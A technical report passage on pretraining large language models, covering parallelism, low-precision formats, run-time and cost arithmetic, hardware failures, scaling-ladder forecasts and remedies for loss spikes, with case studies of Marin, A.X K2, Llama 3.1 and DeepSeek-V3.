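In tensor parallelism, each chip multiplies by part of a matrix, and the chips then add their results. They do this in every layer, so the method is practical only over very fast links. It also works better with large matrices. Each of Kimi K2's experts is only 2,048 numbers wide, and splitting one across eight chips would leave each chip a piece 256 numbers wide, which is too narrow to process efficiently.

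Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers, called a stage. A stage sends its output to the next one, which is little data compared with the other methods. The disadvantage is idle time. At the start of a step, the later stages wait for the forward pass to reach them, and at the end they have nothing left to do while the backward pass works its way back to the first stage. To reduce this, the software divides the batch into micro-batches and sends them through one after another. With $p$ stages, $m$ micro-batches and $v$ separate blocks of layers per stage, the ratio of idle time to working time is

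$$\frac{p-1}{v \times m}.$$

A.X K2 used 8 pipeline stages with two blocks each. Its batch of 16,384 sequences gave each pipeline 64 micro-batches, so the chips' idle time was about 5.5% of their working time.

Expert parallelism applies only to MoE models. It places different experts on different chips and leaves each expert whole, so in every MoE layer each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

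Developers combine these methods, and the layouts for Llama 3.1 405B and A.X K2 show how differently they treat dense and sparse models:

| | Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | A.X K2 (MoE) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,384 H100 | 512 B200 |
| Chips sharing each matrix | 8 | 1 |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 8 |
| Chips sharing each layer's experts | – | 8 |
| Copies of the model | 128 | 8 |

Meta split every matrix across the eight chips of a server, which have fast links to each other. SK Telecom used the same fast links for expert traffic and didn't split matrices. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report*, the B200's larger memory let the company use half as many pipeline stages as it had for A.X K1. For the later training on long documents, both companies also split each sequence across several chips, a method called context parallelism.

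An MoE model's attention layers and experts may need different layouts. Older software could split the experts across only as many chips as there were data-parallel groups. In a 256-chip example from Nvidia's engineers, that limit was 8 chips. Removing it allowed the experts to be split across 64 chips without changing the attention layers.

### Why experts need fast links

If a chip starts with $T$ tokens, each token uses $K$ experts and $h$ numbers represent a token, then standard expert parallelism over $P$ chips makes each chip send about

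$$T \times K \times h \times \frac{P-1}{P}$$

numbers per layer, and the results then have to come back. For A.X K2, $T$ is 16,384, $K$ is 8 and $h$ is 7,168. With eight chips, each one would send about 820 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes in 16 bits. Newer software sends a token only once to each chip, even if several of its experts are there, so the real traffic is lower.

The speed of these transfers depends on how many chips share fast links. In a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, lets each chip exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others, or 0.9 terabytes each way. Each chip's network link outside the rack carries 0.1 terabytes (800 gigabits) per second each way, about one-ninth as much.

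Nvidia's engineers measured how long it takes to send tokens to their experts on the older GB200 racks, which also connect 72 chips, and on H100s, which usually come in servers of eight:

| Chips sharing the experts | H100 (milliseconds) | GB200 (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.49 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 3.06 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 4.63 | 0.68 |

Going from 8 to 64 chips made the transfer take seven times as long on H100s but only 1.7 times as long on GB200s. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, each with two transfers in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for a total of 232. With 64 chips, these would take about a second per micro-batch on H100s and a sixth of a second on GB200s.

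Before any optimization, expert traffic took up 40% to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time on H100s when 64 chips shared the experts, and about 20% on the GB200 rack. Software can hide most of this time by sending data for one micro-batch while the chip computes on another. On H100s, this brought the visible delay below 5%. However, some of the chip's processing units have to handle the traffic, which made the matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient.

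A team without large racks can keep the traffic inside a server, as SK Telecom did when training A.X K2. Each chip then has to hold more experts. For A.X K2, each chip held 32 of the 256 experts in each layer.

### Training in 16, 8 and 4 bits

Numbers with fewer bits take less memory and less time to send, and recent chips can multiply them faster. On Nvidia's B200, each halving of the bits roughly doubles the peak speed.

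Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, too few to cover both the largest and the smallest numbers in a model. SK Telecom therefore used a format called MXFP8, in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor. This lets one block cover values around 0.001 and another cover values around 100. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16. Before scaling, its numbers can take only 15 values: zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. One very large number can therefore cause smaller numbers in its block to be rounded to zero. If the largest is 600, the scaling factor has to be about 100, and any number between -25 and 25 becomes zero.

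Using fewer bits mainly improves speed. The memory savings are modest because the optimizer still needs precise numbers. A.X K2 used 8-bit weights for the arithmetic, but its gradients and master weights were 32-bit and its optimizer averages were 16-bit. Together these took about 13 bytes per parameter, compared with the usual 16. For DeepSeek-V3, only about 32 of the 131 gigabytes of activations can safely be stored in fewer bits. Storing those in 8 bits saves 16 gigabytes, and 4 bits would save 24.

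Four-bit training is newer than 8-bit training, but it has now worked for a model in this report's size range. Nvidia had previously trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that its loss stayed close to that of the same model trained in 8 bits. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, that Nvidia trained on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in 4 bits.

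Several techniques made this possible. The software rounded gradients at random, so that 2.3 became 3 with a probability of 30% and 2 otherwise, which keeps the average correct. Before some of the rounding, it also mixed the numbers in each block to spread out extreme values. Nvidia kept the last 16 of the 108 layers in higher precision, along with the attention matrices and several other parts. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that such exceptions are necessary in tests on smaller models trained on up to a trillion tokens.

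To estimate how much 4-bit training reduced quality, Nvidia continued training copies of the model from 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens in 16 bits, each for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher. This comparison is only a proxy for a full 16-bit run, which would have been very expensive. In the two earlier tests the gap was still growing slightly, from just under 0.3% to just over it, so a full run might have shown a larger gap.

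At a loss of 1.5, even a 0.3% gap amounts to 0.0045, and a run of 20 trillion tokens would need roughly 60% more data to make up for it, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula for dense models. Developers can probably close much of the gap by switching to 16-bit precision near the end of training, which narrowed it for the 12-billion-parameter model.

Teams also have to be careful about where they reduce numerical precision. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training diverged after about 8 trillion tokens because Nvidia had begun summing the output layer's gradients in 16 bits. Training recovered when Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint and summed them in 32 bits.

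### Estimating how long a run takes

The length of a run follows from its compute and the speed of the chips:

$$\text{days} = \frac{\text{training FLOPs}}{\text{chips} \times \text{useful FLOPs per second per chip} \times 86{,}400}.$$

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. Useful FLOPs are those counted by the $6ND$ rule, so recomputed activations don't count. The speed is the hardest part to know in advance, but anyone can work it out for a finished run. For A.X K2, 33 billion active parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens give about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs. With 512 B200s and about 70 days,

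$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{24}}{512 \times 70 \times 86{,}400} \approx 5.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOPs per second per chip}.$$

Dividing this by the chip's peak speed gives the model FLOPs utilization (MFU). The B200's peak is about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs per second in 8 bits and half that in 16 bits, so A.X K2's MFU was about 12% of the 8-bit peak or 23% of the 16-bit peak. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported 38% to 43% of its chips' 16-bit peak.

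Much of this difference comes from the MoE design. Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time of Llama 3.1 405B but less than half of DeepSeek-V3's, according to Nvidia's engineers. The rest of DeepSeek-V3's time goes to routing, moving data and many small operations. A.X K2's chips also did about a third more arithmetic than is counted in the formula, because they recomputed activations. A new normalization step slowed training by another 5%. The 70 days presumably include interruptions, which Meta's figures seem to leave out.

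An MoE can be a good choice despite a low MFU. It gets perhaps half as much speed from the hardware as a dense model does, but sparsity cuts the compute needed by much more than half.

Mistral AI trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s. Its successor, Mistral Large 4, has one trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centers, according to the company's launch post. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives the number as 4,000, which is probably rounded. Mistral released the weights later in October 2026.

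The table compares these clusters using the formula. The row for Mistral Large 3 assumes the $3.84 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second that SK Telecom expected from an H200, and the row for Mistral Large 4 assumes the speed that A.X K2 achieved, so both rows are only estimates.

| Model | Chips | Active parameters | Days per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100 | 405 billion | 4.3 |
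| Mistral Large 3 | 3,000 H200 | 41 billion | 2.5 |
| A.X K2 | 512 B200 | 33 billion | 8.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3,800 Grace Blackwell | 49 billion | 1.7 |

At this rate, Mistral could train its trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens in about five weeks. Training a dense model of the same size on the same data would take 212 days, even on Meta's much larger cluster.

Much higher speeds are possible. In a blog post, Nvidia reports $1.648 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips in GB300 racks, compared with $6.06 \times 10^{14}$ in earlier results on GB200s. At the higher speed, 512 chips could do A.X K2's training in 22 days. But this is a vendor's best case, from a benchmark Nvidia had spent months tuning, so it is a poor basis for planning a run.

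Most of the threefold gain seems to come from software, although the post presents it as the progress of one hardware generation. By March 2026, Nvidia's engineers had reached $1.048 \times 10^{15}$ on GB200s and $1.233 \times 10^{15}$ on GB300s, a difference of only 18%. A team that already has its chips may therefore be able to speed up its run considerably without buying anything.

### Hardware failures and checkpoints

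Every chip in a training run has to finish its part of a step before the next one can begin, so a single broken chip can stop thousands of others. Meta kept a log for 54 days of Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training. It recorded 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
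| GPU memory | 91 | 22% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other | 59 | 14% |

Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware that had failed or probably had failed. It reported that faulty GPUs caused 30.1% of them, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.

Meta's run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, yet more than 90% of the time went to useful training. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

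Restarts depend on checkpoints, which are saved copies of everything needed to continue the run. A checkpoint includes the master weights, the optimizer's averages and the position in the training data. It can omit the gradients, because the next step will compute them again. The weights and averages take about 12 bytes per parameter, or about 12 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Meta's storage system could sustain 2 terabytes per second, enough to write a checkpoint of that size in six seconds. After a failure, the software replaces the broken server, loads the last checkpoint on every chip and repeats the steps since then.

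Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. If a save pauses training for $s$ seconds, the software saves every $t$ seconds, and failures come every $F$ seconds on average, the fraction of time lost is about

$$\frac{s}{t} + \frac{t}{2F},$$

because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. This is lowest at $t = \sqrt{2sF}$. With Meta's failure rate and a pause of 10 seconds, the best interval is about 8 minutes, and saving and repeated work cost about 4% of the time. If each restart took another 10 minutes, the total loss would be just under 10%, close to what Meta reported.

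Smaller clusters lose much less time to interruptions. Meta's log shows roughly one unexpected interruption for every 2,100 chip-days of use. If B200s are equally reliable, a cluster of 512 would stop about once every four days, or 17 times during A.X K2's training. With the same assumptions about pauses and restarts, it would lose less than 1% of its time. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on Meta's cluster would take 212 days and be interrupted about 1,600 times.

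Some faults don't stop the run. A slow chip can hold up thousands of others while appearing healthy, and Meta had to build tools to find such chips. Six of the interruptions in its log came from silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Throughput also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

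## Predicting the result and keeping the run stable

When a chip breaks, the software loads the last checkpoint and training continues. A fault in the recipe is harder to undo. If the learning rate is slightly too high for the model's size, training may look normal for trillions of tokens before the loss rises sharply, and by then every recent checkpoint may have the same problem. A team that can afford only one large run can't find good settings by trying several at full size, so it tests the recipe on much smaller models and uses the results to predict how the large one will turn out.

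These tests take little compute. Marin's test models for its 535-billion-parameter model used about 1% as much compute as the final run, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网. Marin planned about 80 days for the final run, so the whole cluster could have trained the test models in less than a day at the same speed.

### Ladders of small models

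Researchers call a series of test models like this a scaling ladder. All the models follow the same recipe, and each uses several times as much compute as the one before. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. The team trains small models at a range of compute budgets. If it hasn't settled the balance between size and data, it trains several sizes at each budget and keeps the best.
2. It fits a curve to the final losses, such as $L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$, where $C$ is the training compute and the other letters are constants. The curve gives the expected loss at the full budget.
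3. It works out how the best learning rate and batch size change along the ladder, and extends those trends to the large model.
4. It publishes the predicted loss and launches the run.

Meta used a similar series of smaller training runs to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Publishing the forecast in advance is less common, and it prevents the team from quietly changing its prediction after seeing the result.

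The third step is necessary because the best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. In a wider model, each output is a sum over more inputs, so changing every weight by the same amount changes the output more. Longer runs also need a lower rate. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the formula that Marin fitted to its small runs:

$$\eta = 0.0876 \times D^{-0.346} \times h^{-0.345} \times \sqrt{B}.$$

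Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, $h$ is the length of the list of numbers representing each token, and $B$ is the number of tokens per step. Doubling either $D$ or $h$ lowers the rate by 21%. Quadrupling $B$ doubles the rate, because a gradient averaged over more tokens is less noisy and the optimizer can safely take a larger step.

For the 535B model, with 18 trillion tokens, lists of 6,144 numbers and 46.1 million tokens per step, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00076. Marin used this rate for the few parts of the model it trained with Adam. It trained most of the matrices with a variant of Muon, a newer optimizer, at a rate 13/3 times as high, or about 0.0033.

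### Delphi and the runs that followed

Marin first tested its forecasting on Delphi, a set of dense models trained with between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOPs. At each of the smaller budgets, it trained models of several sizes, as Meta had. The model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes one that Marin deliberately made far from the best size, with 6.7 billion parameters and only 7 billion training tokens.

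The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters, and Marin trained it on about 630 billion tokens. Marin published a forecast of its final loss based on runs that used at most 1/300 of the compute, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The training settings had to change a great deal with scale. The 6.7-billion-parameter model processed 32 sequences per step, while the 25-billion-parameter model processed 2,048. For longer runs, Delphi multiplies the learning rate by $(T_0/T)^{0.3}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $T_0$ is 2.5 billion. This correction alone cut the largest model's learning rate to about a fifth.

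The next model was an MoE with 129 billion parameters. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) quotes Percy Liang, the Stanford professor who co-founded Marin, on its forecast loss of 2.252. The final loss was lower, and Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports that it was within 1% of the forecast, so it must have been between 2.23 and 2.25. A third model, Snowball, also finished within 1% of its target, and neither MoE run had any loss spikes.

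| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Distance from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi 25B | 25 billion | 25 billion (dense) | 0.63 trillion | $1 \times 10^{23}$ | within 0.2% |
| Marin 129B | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | $1 \times 10^{23}$ | within 1% |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | within 1% |

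These percentages make the forecasts look more precise than they are, because no model can remove most of the loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best dense model for $10^{23}$ FLOPs has a loss of about 2.03, and only 0.21 of that comes from limited size and data. Lowering the loss by 0.2% would take about 11% more compute, and lowering it by 1% would take about 75% more. A run whose loss was 1% above its forecast would have done no better than a run that matched its forecast with 40% less compute. The Delphi forecast was therefore very good, but a result within 1% mainly shows that nothing went badly wrong.

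Hall reports that Marin's switch to MoE let the 129B run reach its loss with 6.7 times less compute than the dense Delphi recipe would have needed. The actual speedup on the Google chips it used was 3.6 times.

### Choosing the size of Marin 535B

Marin then scaled up to a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. A foundation's gift paid for the compute, and ten people worked on the project full-time. They had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips from July 15, 2026, and wanted to produce the best model they could by December.

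Dial, who led the design, started from the deadline and allowed about 25 days to get everything working on the new hardware, 80 days for training and 15 days in reserve. Each week before the launch, the team asked whether spending another week speeding up the software would produce a better model than starting training immediately. A week is about 9% of an 80-day run, so a week's work had to make training nearly 10% faster to make up for the lost time.

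The training speed Marin achieved mattered more to its design than learning efficiency or inference speed. An architecture that learns more per FLOP doesn't help if the chips run it slowly. Marin had planned a model of 360 billion parameters, the largest that would fit in one rack if the chips fetched each layer's weights as they needed them. Wojdyla (2026) explains in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that leaving the experts in place and sending the tokens to them made room for 535 billion parameters, with the same 23 billion active.

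As a result of that change, the software dropped some of the assignments of tokens to experts, because each expert had a fixed number of places and the router sometimes sent it more tokens than it could take. In the main run, 3.4% of assignments were dropped. If the drops were independent of each other, about a quarter of all tokens would have missed at least one of their eight assigned experts in any given layer. Two shared experts still processed every token, which limits the effect of the drops.

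The run reached an MFU of 21.5%, close to A.X K2's 23%. It's possible to check this against the schedule. A step of 46.1 million tokens matches 11 racks with 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, and Marin counted on 64 working chips per rack, so 704 chips were training and the rest were presumably in reserve. Taking $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs per second as the 16-bit peak of each chip, and the $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs that Liang announced for the run,

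$$\frac{2.7 \times 10^{24}}{704 \times 0.215 \times (2.5 \times 10^{15}) \times 86{,}400} \approx 83 \text{ days}.$$

The plan gave the model 783 tokens per active parameter, even more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 673.

Dial also wanted to avoid risk. A company that needs the best product on the market gains little from a model that falls just short, so it may reasonably gamble on an unproven design. Marin was trying to get closer to the frontier, and a slightly worse model would still be useful to researchers, but a failed run would not. The team therefore stayed close to the architecture of its two earlier MoE models. The evidence that this design was stable would not have applied to a very different one, so any large change needed a correspondingly large advantage to justify it.

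### Faults found before the launch

What worried Dial most was problems that nobody had thought to look for. He kept the new hardware as busy as possible in the month before the launch and read through many plots by hand. This turned up several faults:

- In about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps, the measured size of the output layer's weights collapsed. The cause was an error in how the GPU software calculated it when the layer was split across chips. The full run had about 390,000 steps, so it could have hit this fault dozens of times. Marin replaced the calculation with a more explicit one.
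- The embedding, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, looked stable at the planned learning rate. But in a small test model, the largest spike in its gradient was 6 times the median at that rate, 60 times at a rate 1.2 times as high, and 700 times at 1.4 times. The cause was an optimizer setting that keeps the overall size of a matrix constant during training. Marin stopped applying it to the embedding, and the spikes went away.
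- In long runs on small models, the loss blew up unless Marin penalized large logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token. A scaling factor just before the output layer kept growing, and the logits grew with it.

The embedding fault is a good reason to test settings slightly worse than the planned ones. The model was fine at the planned rate, but with almost no margin, and a larger model might have failed.

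The penalty in the last case is known as z-loss. With $z_j$ for the logit of token $j$, Marin added

$$10^{-4} \times \left(\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}\right)^2$$

to the ordinary loss. If the logarithm is 10, the penalty is only 0.01. If it grows to 100, the penalty is 1, a lot compared with a total loss of about 2.

Marin's scaling ladder for this run had four models, from 1.6 billion parameters (61 million active) to 27.7 billion (1.2 billion active). The gradients in these models grew far beyond their normal size as the runs got longer, which is how the team learned it needed the penalty. 虎嗅网 reports that in some of the small models, the gradients grew during the first 40% of training and then shrank as the learning rate fell, so the same pattern in the large run would not be a reason to stop it.

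The Marin team also decided in advance that if hardware failures or a drop in speed delayed the run during its first quarter, it could cut the number of tokens and recalculate the learning-rate schedule and data mixture to match.

### The forecast for Marin 535B

Marin launched the run in August. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs the team, announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, which measures how well a model predicts text from hundreds of different sources. The forecast was based on runs 300 times smaller, and the predicted score is in the project's GitHub record. Using a fixed set of test documents makes sense because the training loss depends on what the model is reading, and Marin changed the data mixture during the run.

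Two weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was going "almost boringly well" and as predicted. Chips failed, but the software recovered without help, and the team never needed a pager system. During the run, the team changed how the model routed tokens to experts and lengthened the training sequences from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Training finished on November 5, nearly four weeks before the announced date of December 1.

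It's unclear how close the finished model came to its Paloma forecast, and Marin doesn't seem to have published benchmark results for it yet. Open Athena described the forecast as a lower bound on performance, because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. A result better than the forecast could therefore mean that the improvements worked or that the scaling law was too pessimistic. The stability of the run is easier to judge. The largest model Marin had previously trained with this recipe had 129 billion parameters, and the recipe still worked with four times as many parameters and more than 20 times the compute.

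### Loss spikes

Marin's earlier runs were much less stable. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss over a few steps. An unusually large update moves the weights to values that give poor predictions, which produces large gradients and may lead to more bad updates. Most spikes fade quickly and do little harm, but some keep recurring, and sometimes the loss never recovers.

The best-documented case of loss spikes is Marin 32B, a dense model from 2025 that had far more of them than the 8-billion-parameter model before it. Its gradient norm (the square root of the sum of all the squared gradients) was normally about 0.2 and usually shot up just before a spike. The size of the optimizer's update rose even earlier.

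After about 56,000 steps, the team tried to limit the damage by shrinking any gradient with a norm above 0.2, down from a limit of 1.0. At 72,000 steps it also began cutting back any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average, and it later skipped some updates. These measures may have made the spikes milder, but at 80,000 steps, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes became unmanageable.

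Restarting from the last good checkpoint with a rebuilt optimizer state stopped the spikes for only a few thousand steps. Switching to Marin's next option, Muon, also failed. Marin then changed the model's attention by adding QK-Norm. The loss rose at first and took about 10 billion tokens to recover, but the spikes did not return.

A jump in the training loss can come from the order of the data rather than from an unstable model. Late in the same run, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test documents didn't change. The software had shuffled the training data badly, leaving similar documents in long stretches, and the loss shifted when the model reached a different kind of text. Shuffling the data better fixed the problem.

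### Growing attention scores

QK-Norm works on the scores that attention uses to decide how much one token should draw on another. The model multiplies the list of numbers for each token by two matrices, giving a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$, and computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the two lists. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, in proportion to $e^{s_{ij}}$. If one score is 10 higher than the rest, that token already gets about 22,000 times as much weight as any other. The score depends on the product of two matrices, so if both double in size, it quadruples. When scores reach the hundreds, a small change in the weights can switch all of a head's attention from one token to another, and the updates become erratic.

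QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a fixed length before multiplying them. With the usual length of $\sqrt{d}$, no score can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, or about 11 when each query and key has 128 numbers. Marin 32B is fairly strong evidence that this works, since the spikes stopped when the team added QK-Norm mid-run, after other fixes had failed. The team also warmed up the learning rate again at the same time, but the earlier restarts suggest that this alone would not have been enough. It's not clear that every large model needs QK-Norm. Meta seems to have trained Llama 3.1 405B without it. Marin also did a trial run of a 70-billion-parameter model without it, which is partly why the team had thought the 32B model would be safe.

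Moonshot AI ran into the same problem with Muon. A model learns more from each token with Muon than with Adam, but in the company's experiments attention scores exploded more often. In a trial MoE with 53 billion parameters, the highest scores quickly passed 1,000. The company couldn't use QK-Norm for Kimi K2 because the model saves memory by storing its keys in compressed form and never reconstructs them in full when it generates text.

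Its solution, QK-clip, changes the weights instead. After each step, the software looks up the highest score $S$ that each attention head produced. If it is above 100, the software multiplies that head's query and key matrices by

$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{S}}.$$

For a head with a top score of 400, the rule halves both matrices, which brings the score down to 100. It leaves heads with top scores below 100 unchanged. The rule is slightly different for the part of the key that all heads share.

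*Kimi K2* reports that the highest attention scores soon reached QK-clip's limit of 100, stayed there for roughly the first 30% of training and then fell on their own. Moonshot AI trained the trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, but it never trained a Kimi K2 without QK-clip to see whether that run would have failed. In a test on two much smaller models, a stricter limit of 30 had almost no effect on the loss, so the method seems to do no harm.

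### Outliers in the experts

Instability can also start outside the attention layers. DeepSeek could normalize the queries and keys in DeepSeek-V4, so it didn't need QK-clip, but training still had loss spikes. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. *DeepSeek-V4* traces the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse.

DeepSeek found two remedies. One is to compute the router's choices with an older copy of the model. At each step, the software selects experts for a future batch, stores the selection and uses it some steps later with the updated model. An extreme value then can't immediately change where tokens go, which may be what breaks the cycle. This adds about 20% to the time per step, so DeepSeek used it only in response to spikes. When the software detected one, it went back to a slightly earlier point in training, used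 the delayed choices for a while and then resumed normal training.

The other remedy limits the extreme values directly. Inside each expert, the model computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them together, so two moderately large values can produce a huge one. DeepSeek kept the numbers in one list between -10 and 10 and capped those in the other at 10, so no product can be much larger than 100.

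DeepSeek says both methods kept training stable, but that it doesn't have a full theoretical explanation of why they work. Without one, or a full-scale comparison with one method removed, it's hard for other teams to know whether a model with a different router would need these methods, or whether they would be enough.

Arcee AI, an American startup, also blamed uneven routing for much of the instability in MoE training. It trained Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters and 13 billion active, on 17 trillion tokens without loss spikes. AI Council's *Trinity*, the description of a conference talk on the run, credits a new way of balancing the experts that adjusts each expert's bias using a running average of past corrections. Arcee also mixed documents more evenly between batches. Because Arcee made several changes together, the absence of spikes doesn't show which of them mattered,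 and the same is true of Marin 535B.

### Forecasting what the model can do

A forecast of the loss is a poor guide to whether the model will be useful. Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts beyond a certain point made models worse at mathematics even as the loss kept falling. Scores on tests of specific skills are also harder to forecast than the loss, because small models often can't do the tasks at all. Marin reports that Delphi models trained with less than about $10^{21}$ FLOPs score near chance on ordinary benchmarks, even while they are improving in ways the scores don't show. For example, the probability a model assigns to the right answer on a multiple-choice question might rise from 10% to 30%, but the model still gets the question wrong if it assigns a higher probability to another answer.

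Marin therefore forecasts benchmark scores in two stages. It first predicts a smoother measure $s$ from compute, such as the probability that the model gives the right answer. It then converts this into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models:

$$\text{accuracy} = c + \frac{m - c}{1 + e^{-k(s - s_0)}},$$

where $c$ is the score from guessing, $m$ is the highest achievable score, and $k$ and $s_0$ set how steep the curve is and where it rises. In the steep middle part, a small error in the first stage becomes a large error in the score. The second stage also assumes that the new model turns probabilities into correct answers in the same way as the older ones, which may not hold if its training data is very different.

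Meta used the same approach to predict the score of Llama 3.1 405B on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute and only slightly underestimated the final result. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the model answered about 96% of the questions correctly and the curve is almost flat near the top. Even a large error in the first stage could have had little effect on the predicted score. Average scores over many tests are generally easier to predict than the score on a single test, since some of the errors cancel out.

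How far a team can extrapolate also depends on the size of its largest test models. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool covering forecasts for the later stage of training on selected data, lets users remove the largest runs from the ladder one by one. The predictions for bigger models get worse as soon as users remove the largest of the small runs, and the fit fails if they remove many more.

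Small models can still help a team choose what to train on. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin divided its data into 200 groups by topic and quality, trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures, and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture. Comparing mixtures by training loss would have been misleading. Snowball's training loss, for instance, is lower partly because its training data included more code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

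Benchmark scores can go wrong for reasons that no scaling law would predict. During the last stage of training Marin 32B, the team accidentally included test questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. This should have raised the model's GSM8K score, but the score was about 22 points below that of the weakest comparable model. The leaked copies lacked some formatting marks that the standard test uses, and those marks made the model perform worse. After the team repeated the stage with clean data and better shuffling, the score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

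Post-training makes the outcome even harder to predict. Snowball's pre-training loss was within 1% of its target, but the team then made more than 100 post-trained versions before settling on the one it released, and most of them got worse on at least some tests. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that the released model is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer also compared models after adjusting for the compute each had used, partly to improve score forecasts. Snowball ranked first, but its small lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant, and Feuer calls the science behind such comparisons immature.

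## Adding up the cost

Marin post-trained more than 100 Snowball models, but Feuer counts only 14 in the lineage of the one Marin released. The others also took chip time and staff time. Published training costs usually cover only the final run, which is the easiest cost to calculate but may be well under half of the total for a sparse model.

Developers price a run in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour, so

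$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{training FLOPs}}{\text{useful FLOPs per second per chip} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}.$$

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

The best-known result of this formula is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made this version of the H100 to comply with US export rules, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the total by stage:

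| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed hourly rental price, so the total is what someone else might have paid for the same hours, not what DeepSeek spent.

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours look right. It needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* multiplies the same numbers and gets about $5.3 million for pre-training, which confirms the arithmetic but not the inputs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a more independent check because it estimates the compute from the model's size. It predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours,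 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, mostly because it uses a lower price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

The $6ND$ rule gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs for pre-training, so each chip sustained about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOPs per second. That is about a third of the H800's 16-bit peak, which is plausible for a well-tuned MoE.

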